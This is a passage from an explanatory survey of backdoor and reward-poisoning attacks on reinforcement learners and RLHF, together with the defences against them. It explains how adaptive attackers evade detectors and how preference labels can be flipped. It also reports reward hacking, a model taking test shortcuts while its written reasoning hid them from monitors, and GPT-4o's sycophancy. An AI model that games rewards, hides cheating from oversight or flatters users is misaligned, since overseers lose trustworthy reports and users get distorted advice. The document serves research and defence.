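| Phone network, trigger works fairly often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. For the ant, random search did as well as PolicyCleanse, so a 60% detection rate there is little evidence of how effective the method is.

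Once the search has found a trigger, the defender can watch for similar actions by the opponent and use the simulator to plan a safer response. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a policy without a backdoor. The ant's win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy.

### Detecting triggers while the policy runs

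Other defences ignore the trigger and look for unusual behaviour. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, record how likely each action is in normal operation, then compute a drift score at every step:

½ × sum over actions of ((current probability − normal average) / normal standard deviation)².

If a policy normally chooses left and right with probability 0.5 each (standard deviation 0.1) and now chooses left with probability 0.8, the score is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9. When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of normal scores for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the policy's action half the time with the action most common at that point in normal episodes.

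In Breakout, the trigger cut the undefended policy's score from 445 to 33. With BehaviorGuard, the score under attack was 518. SHINE, an older defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, reached 571 but took nearly seven hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. All scores are averages over 1,000 rounds.

The ranking changed when the attacker kept its false rewards within the normal range. SHINE then recovered 72% of the lost performance, down from 107%, and BIRD, another defence that retrains the policy, recovered 64%, down from 88%. (Values above 100% mean the defended policy did better than the original without a trigger.) BehaviorGuard stayed above 100% because it doesn't use rewards.

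*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) judges each step by how unfamiliar it is. It fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment, and the model's uncertainty is low for behaviour close to those episodes and high elsewhere. Because the model requires complete episodes, *PolicyGuard* fills in the unknown future with the endings of stored ones.

In tests on seven games, PolicyGuard scored a step with an active backdoor higher than a normal step about 86% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. The average was about the same for triggers in the image and triggers in an opponent's movements. Another method, STRIP, did better on image triggers, at 90%, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. STRIP fell to 48% when the attacker attached a separate malicious policy and switched to it with an if-statement, while PolicyGuard stayed at about 87%.

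PolicyGuard also detected the newer backdoors that keep rewards in range. In Pong it caught 75% of the affected steps and raised a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. Half the test steps were affected, but triggers would be rare in actual use. If one step in 1,000 were affected, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A defender who stopped the policy at every alarm would stop it about 20 times in a normal 200-step episode. BehaviorGuard's rule of five steps in a row avoids most isolated false alarms but slows the response.

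Comparisons between defences are less reliable than they appear in these papers' tables. With no attack, a 2022 method that projects observations onto a safe subspace kept 48% of the original Breakout score in tests by Yu and colleagues, but 94% in tests by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also couldn't reproduce SHINE's published results, even after using its official code and writing to its first author.

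### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can adapt to the learner without adapting to the defence. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which studies a controller for a wireless network, the attacker flips or shrinks the reward whenever the learner is doing well. It knows the environment and the learning algorithm, but its rule ignores any defence. That matters because attackers can respond to a defence. Limits on rewards weakened or defeated the SleeperNets attack, but its designers then built another attack with those limits in mind.

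Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against attackers who knew the defence, in two of the two-player games. These attackers chose malicious actions close to the policy's normal ones and added noise only until the detector's uncertainty reached its usual level. The policy didn't learn the backdoor when up to 40% of the training data was poisoned. When more was poisoned, it learned the backdoor but played worse without the trigger, and the detector's uncertainty rose well above normal. Guo and Huang conclude that PolicyGuard prevents adaptive attacks in practice, but they tested only one evasion strategy in two games. Their attackers also had to teach the backdoor to the policy's own network, which is unnecessary for an attacker who can attach a separate malicious policy.

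Yu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who try to avoid drift for future work, but their published rule already points to one such attack. The correction starts only after five unusual steps in a row, so a backdoor that misbehaves for four steps and then acts normally for one never activates it. In Pong, four wrong moves at the right moment could lose a point.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different seeds. That helps if parts of the trigger lower the policy's reward, because the search can then build on them. An attacker who knew this could use a trigger like the two-room lock from the lower bounds, where a partly correct sequence has no effect on the reward. With 20 two-way choices, a search of 1,000 episodes would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right sequence. A detector that runs alongside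 the policy could still notice such a backdoor, but only after it had been triggered.

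## Human feedback and deployed systems

A simulated environment supplies the reward, but no environment scores how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models ask people which answers they prefer, and often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who rates an answer can therefore falsify a reward.

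### Language models as online learners

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop behind ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a prompt. The developers rate these responses using a mix of reward signals, then update the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

In online training from human feedback, the model generates the answers that people rate. If false ratings early in training teach it never to express uncertainty, people seldom get to rate answers that express it. Deleting the false ratings later can't recover that missing feedback.

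When a language model writes a single reply, the dynamics are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the next state is that text with the word added. An attacker can't change this rule, so the worst results about changing dynamics, such as the two-room lock, don't apply. Once the model uses tools or holds a conversation, the dynamics are unknown, because nobody can be sure in advance what a web search will return or how a user will answer. An attacker who controls a web page can then write part of the next state.

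Long-term reward matters in both cases. The rating of a reply usually arrives after the last word, so an early word matters mainly for how it affects the rest of the reply. A designer can get around this by treating the whole reply as one action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 words, so the learner has to generalise from very few of them. Treating each reply as one action doesn't help in a conversation, because an answer that earns a thumbs-up now may leave the user worse off ten messages later.

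The timing of human judgements also matters. A reward model trained once on false comparisons gives a reply the same wrong score every time, much like the non-adaptive attacker of Zhang, Ma and colleagues. If developers keep collecting ratings during training, dishonest raters can see the policy's current replies and adapt their ratings to them.

### A guarantee for false comparisons

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a regret bound for an online learner that receives no numerical reward. After each episode, a person compares it with a reference episode chosen before learning began and reports which was better. The person sometimes picks the worse one. Under the logistic model, a common assumption about such choices, the person prefers an episode worth 1 more than the reference 73% of the time. An attacker sees each answer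 before the learner does and can reverse up to C of them over the whole run.

The learner is given an upper limit on C, but only one verdict per episode. It therefore can't ask about the same episode several times and take the majority verdict, which is roughly how an earlier defence by Yang, Lyu and colleagues works.

Ni and Lai's learner maximises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes, instead of the average over all episodes. Suppose a chatbot scores 10 in 95% of its conversations and 0 in the rest. Its overall average is 9.5, but its average in the worst tenth of conversations is only 5. A chatbot that always scores 8 has a higher CVaR at α = 0.1, despite its lower overall average.

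False verdicts do more damage under this objective. If they lead the learner to score the bad conversations at 1 instead of 0, its estimate of the average rises by 0.05, while its estimate for the worst tenth rises by 0.5. In general, an error confined to the worst episodes shifts the estimate for the worst fraction α by up to 1/α times as much as it shifts the average.

As in the linear bandit methods, the learner assumes that rewards are linear in d known features and weights its data by uncertainty, fixing each weight before it sees the corresponding feedback. It then picks the policy that achieves the highest CVaR across all policies and all reward parameters that remain plausible. The policy must track the reward collected so far in the episode, because a bad start can change which action is best for the worst outcomes.

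If the learner knows the dynamics, its regret over T episodes is of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

leaving out smaller terms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. It measures how much a verdict reveals. If rewards differ from the reference by at most 1, κ is about 0.2. If they can differ by 5, the better episode wins over 99% of the time, another verdict in its favour says almost nothing about how much better it is, and κ falls to about 0.007.

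For d = 10, T = 1,000,000, C = 1,000 and κ = 0.2, the bound is 100,000 when α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary average. This is five times the matching bound of 20,000 for a linear bandit that learns from numerical rewards instead of verdicts. When CVaR covers only the worst tenth of episodes (α = 0.1), the noise term rises from 50,000 to 158,000 and the corruption term from 50,000 to 500,000. Each of the worst episodes then counts ten times and the others count zero, which keeps the average weight at one. The corruption term grows more because noise affects all episodes, while the proof must allow for an attacker whose lies all affect the episodes that count ten times.

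Neither S nor H appears in this bound, which looks promising for language models, where a single reply has known dynamics and an enormous number of states. The obstacle is computational, because the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best plausible policy exactly. Ni and Lai could do this in their experiments only because the environment was tiny.

When the dynamics are unknown but few enough to list in a table, the bound gains a term of order

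(H/α)(SA + S√(AT)).

With ten states, four actions, ten steps and α = 0.1, the bound is about 2 million, which is as much as the learner can lose in a million episodes if rewards stay within 1 of the reference. The factor of 1/α arises because small errors about rare events affect the score for the worst outcomes more than the average. If the chatbot's bad conversations rise from 5% to 6%, its average falls by 0.1 but its score for the worst tenth falls by 1. The theorem also requires fixed dynamics that the learner observes correctly, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a web page between episodes.

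### Four attacks on the learner

Ni and Lai tested the method in a two-step environment with nine choices and four possible outcomes. One attacker reversed verdicts at random. Of the other three, one chose verdicts greedily, one used knowledge of the true rewards, and one promoted a misleading target. Each could reverse 20 of 6,000 verdicts, and α was 0.2. The comparison method widened its margins to allow for the same 20 reversals, but gave every verdict full weight. The table shows the range of average regret across the four attacks, from ten trials each.

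| | Dynamics known | Dynamics unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts weighted by uncertainty | 2,600 to 2,700 | 3,560 to 3,630 |
| Full weight, wider margins | 5,370 to 5,500 | 5,940 to 6,030 |

When the dynamics were known, the weighted learner had lower regret in every trial. Against the attacker who knew the true rewards, this held for every number of lies tested, whether or not the dynamics were known.

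A third learner made no allowance for corruption, and it sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones. It explored less because it treated a narrower range of reward weights as plausible, but with 80 reversed verdicts and known dynamics, the true weights fell outside that range in all ten trials. The experiment therefore supports weighting as a form of protection that adds less regret than wide margins. It doesn't establish that protection was worth the added regret under these attacks within 6,000 episodes, but protection might still be worthwhile where a rare disaster would do more harm.

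### When the attacker has the whole data set

Many language models learn from comparisons that people made before training began. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attacks on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of these comparisons without a separate reward model. The attacker tries to make the trained model follow a target policy by reversing as few preference labels as possible.

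The attack relies on the model's preferences being linear in known features, which lets the attacker calculate the effect of reversing any label without knowing what the model will have learned by then. Suppose a label records that answer A beat answer B, and the current model gives this result a probability p. In training, the label moves the model's weights towards A in proportion to 1 − p, while the reversed label would move them towards B in proportion to p. If p is 0.9, for example, the attacker replaces a shift of 0.1 towards A with a shift of 0.9 towards B. The total change is (1 − p) + p, which is 1 for any p.

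At the attacker's target, the honest data pulls the weights away, so the attacker needs a set of reversals whose effects add up to cancel that pull exactly. If the available reversals had effects of 3, 5 and 8 and the attacker needed 11, it would choose the first and third. In practice the effects are vectors with many entries, and deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues therefore give two approximate methods, one based on lattices and one that picks reversals greedily, along with conditions under which each finds the right set.

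They also prove that if the force to be cancelled has length G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) reversals, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. For G = 10 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 50 reversed labels. A defender who is sure that fewer than 50 labels are false can rule out that target, whatever method the attacker uses.

An attacker cannot plan this way against an online learner, because each reversed label changes which answers people compare next, and therefore which labels the attacker can reverse. Even offline, the calculation is exact only for linear models. In a neural network, the effect of reversing a label depends on the current weights, which change throughout training.

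### Rewards that a model can cheat

A reward can also be inaccurate even when no one has tampered with it. Programming tasks often reward a model for passing a set of tests, and the model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes controlled experiments that use openly available models and training tools to repeat earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Reward hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings. The more worrying effect, in which a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in unrelated situations, was serious in some tests but didn't appear consistently.

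Some runs included a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models in these runs still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described the work as an honest attempt to solve the problem, so someone reading it would have missed the false rewards.

An efficient attack needs fewer false rewards as the learner improves. When the reward itself is flawed, however, the learner learns to exploit the flaw, so the share of its rewards that are false grows as it improves. Neither a corruption budget fixed in advance nor a constant corrupted share describes that process well. These experiments also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks on user ratings, since nobody chose the flaws to steer the model towards a particular policy.

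### Attacks and accidents in deployed systems

A regret guarantee against C false rewards holds whatever caused them, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. To check a real case against such a guarantee, one would need to know how many rewards were false and what the system would have learned without them, but companies seldom publish either.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give it as an example of reward poisoning. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed the attack on a coordinated effort by a subset of users who exploited a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016).

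It is therefore unclear whether Tay was a reinforcement learner. The best evidence that it learned from users is the claim on its website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. That claim doesn't mention rewards. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" to make it respond inappropriately, which they could have done without changing anything it had learned. If Tay was only repeating or imitating recent messages, the attackers controlled its inputs, and theorems about false rewards don't apply. Tay provides good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot, but little support for more specific claims.

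OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved reinforcement learning, but OpenAI describes no attacker. The updated model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. For example, suppose users rate sincerely, and an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer scores 0.3 higher on the main signal alone, but if user ratings make up half of the reward, the flattering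 answer scores 0.8 and the honest one 0.7. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the reward.

Those ratings accurately reflected what users liked at the time, so by that benchmark C was zero and the model learned what it should have. Measured against what OpenAI wanted, however, every rating that rewarded flattery was false. A bias like that affects some share of the ratings for as long as training continues. If it reversed 5% of a million verdicts, the corruption term in Ni and Lai's bound would be 2.5 million for the example above with α = 1, which is more than the learner could lose. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which in reinforcement learning terms means it had rewarded each answer for its immediate effect and neglected later effects.

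Before release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one by giving it to a small number of users. The new model did well, but OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings and other signs of user preference, so the test shared the bias it needed to detect. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The comparison also covered the whole update, which included changes to memory and fresher data. Without a version that lacked only the user ratings, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

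Google's case from October 2026 comes closest to a controlled experiment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that directly trained the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

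If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model could satisfy the pressure on its reasoning by taking a shortcut without describing it. Xu, Zeng and Singh saw something similar in their simulations, where a learner in an open field took routes that avoided the moves the attacker penalised.

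Unlike the other two cases, this one can be compared with a similar run, in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the process that set the rewards. Talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in such talk. Still, this was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as a test. Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, according to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The run supports that policy, because a developer who judged it by the model's reasoning alone would have concluded that cheating was declining.
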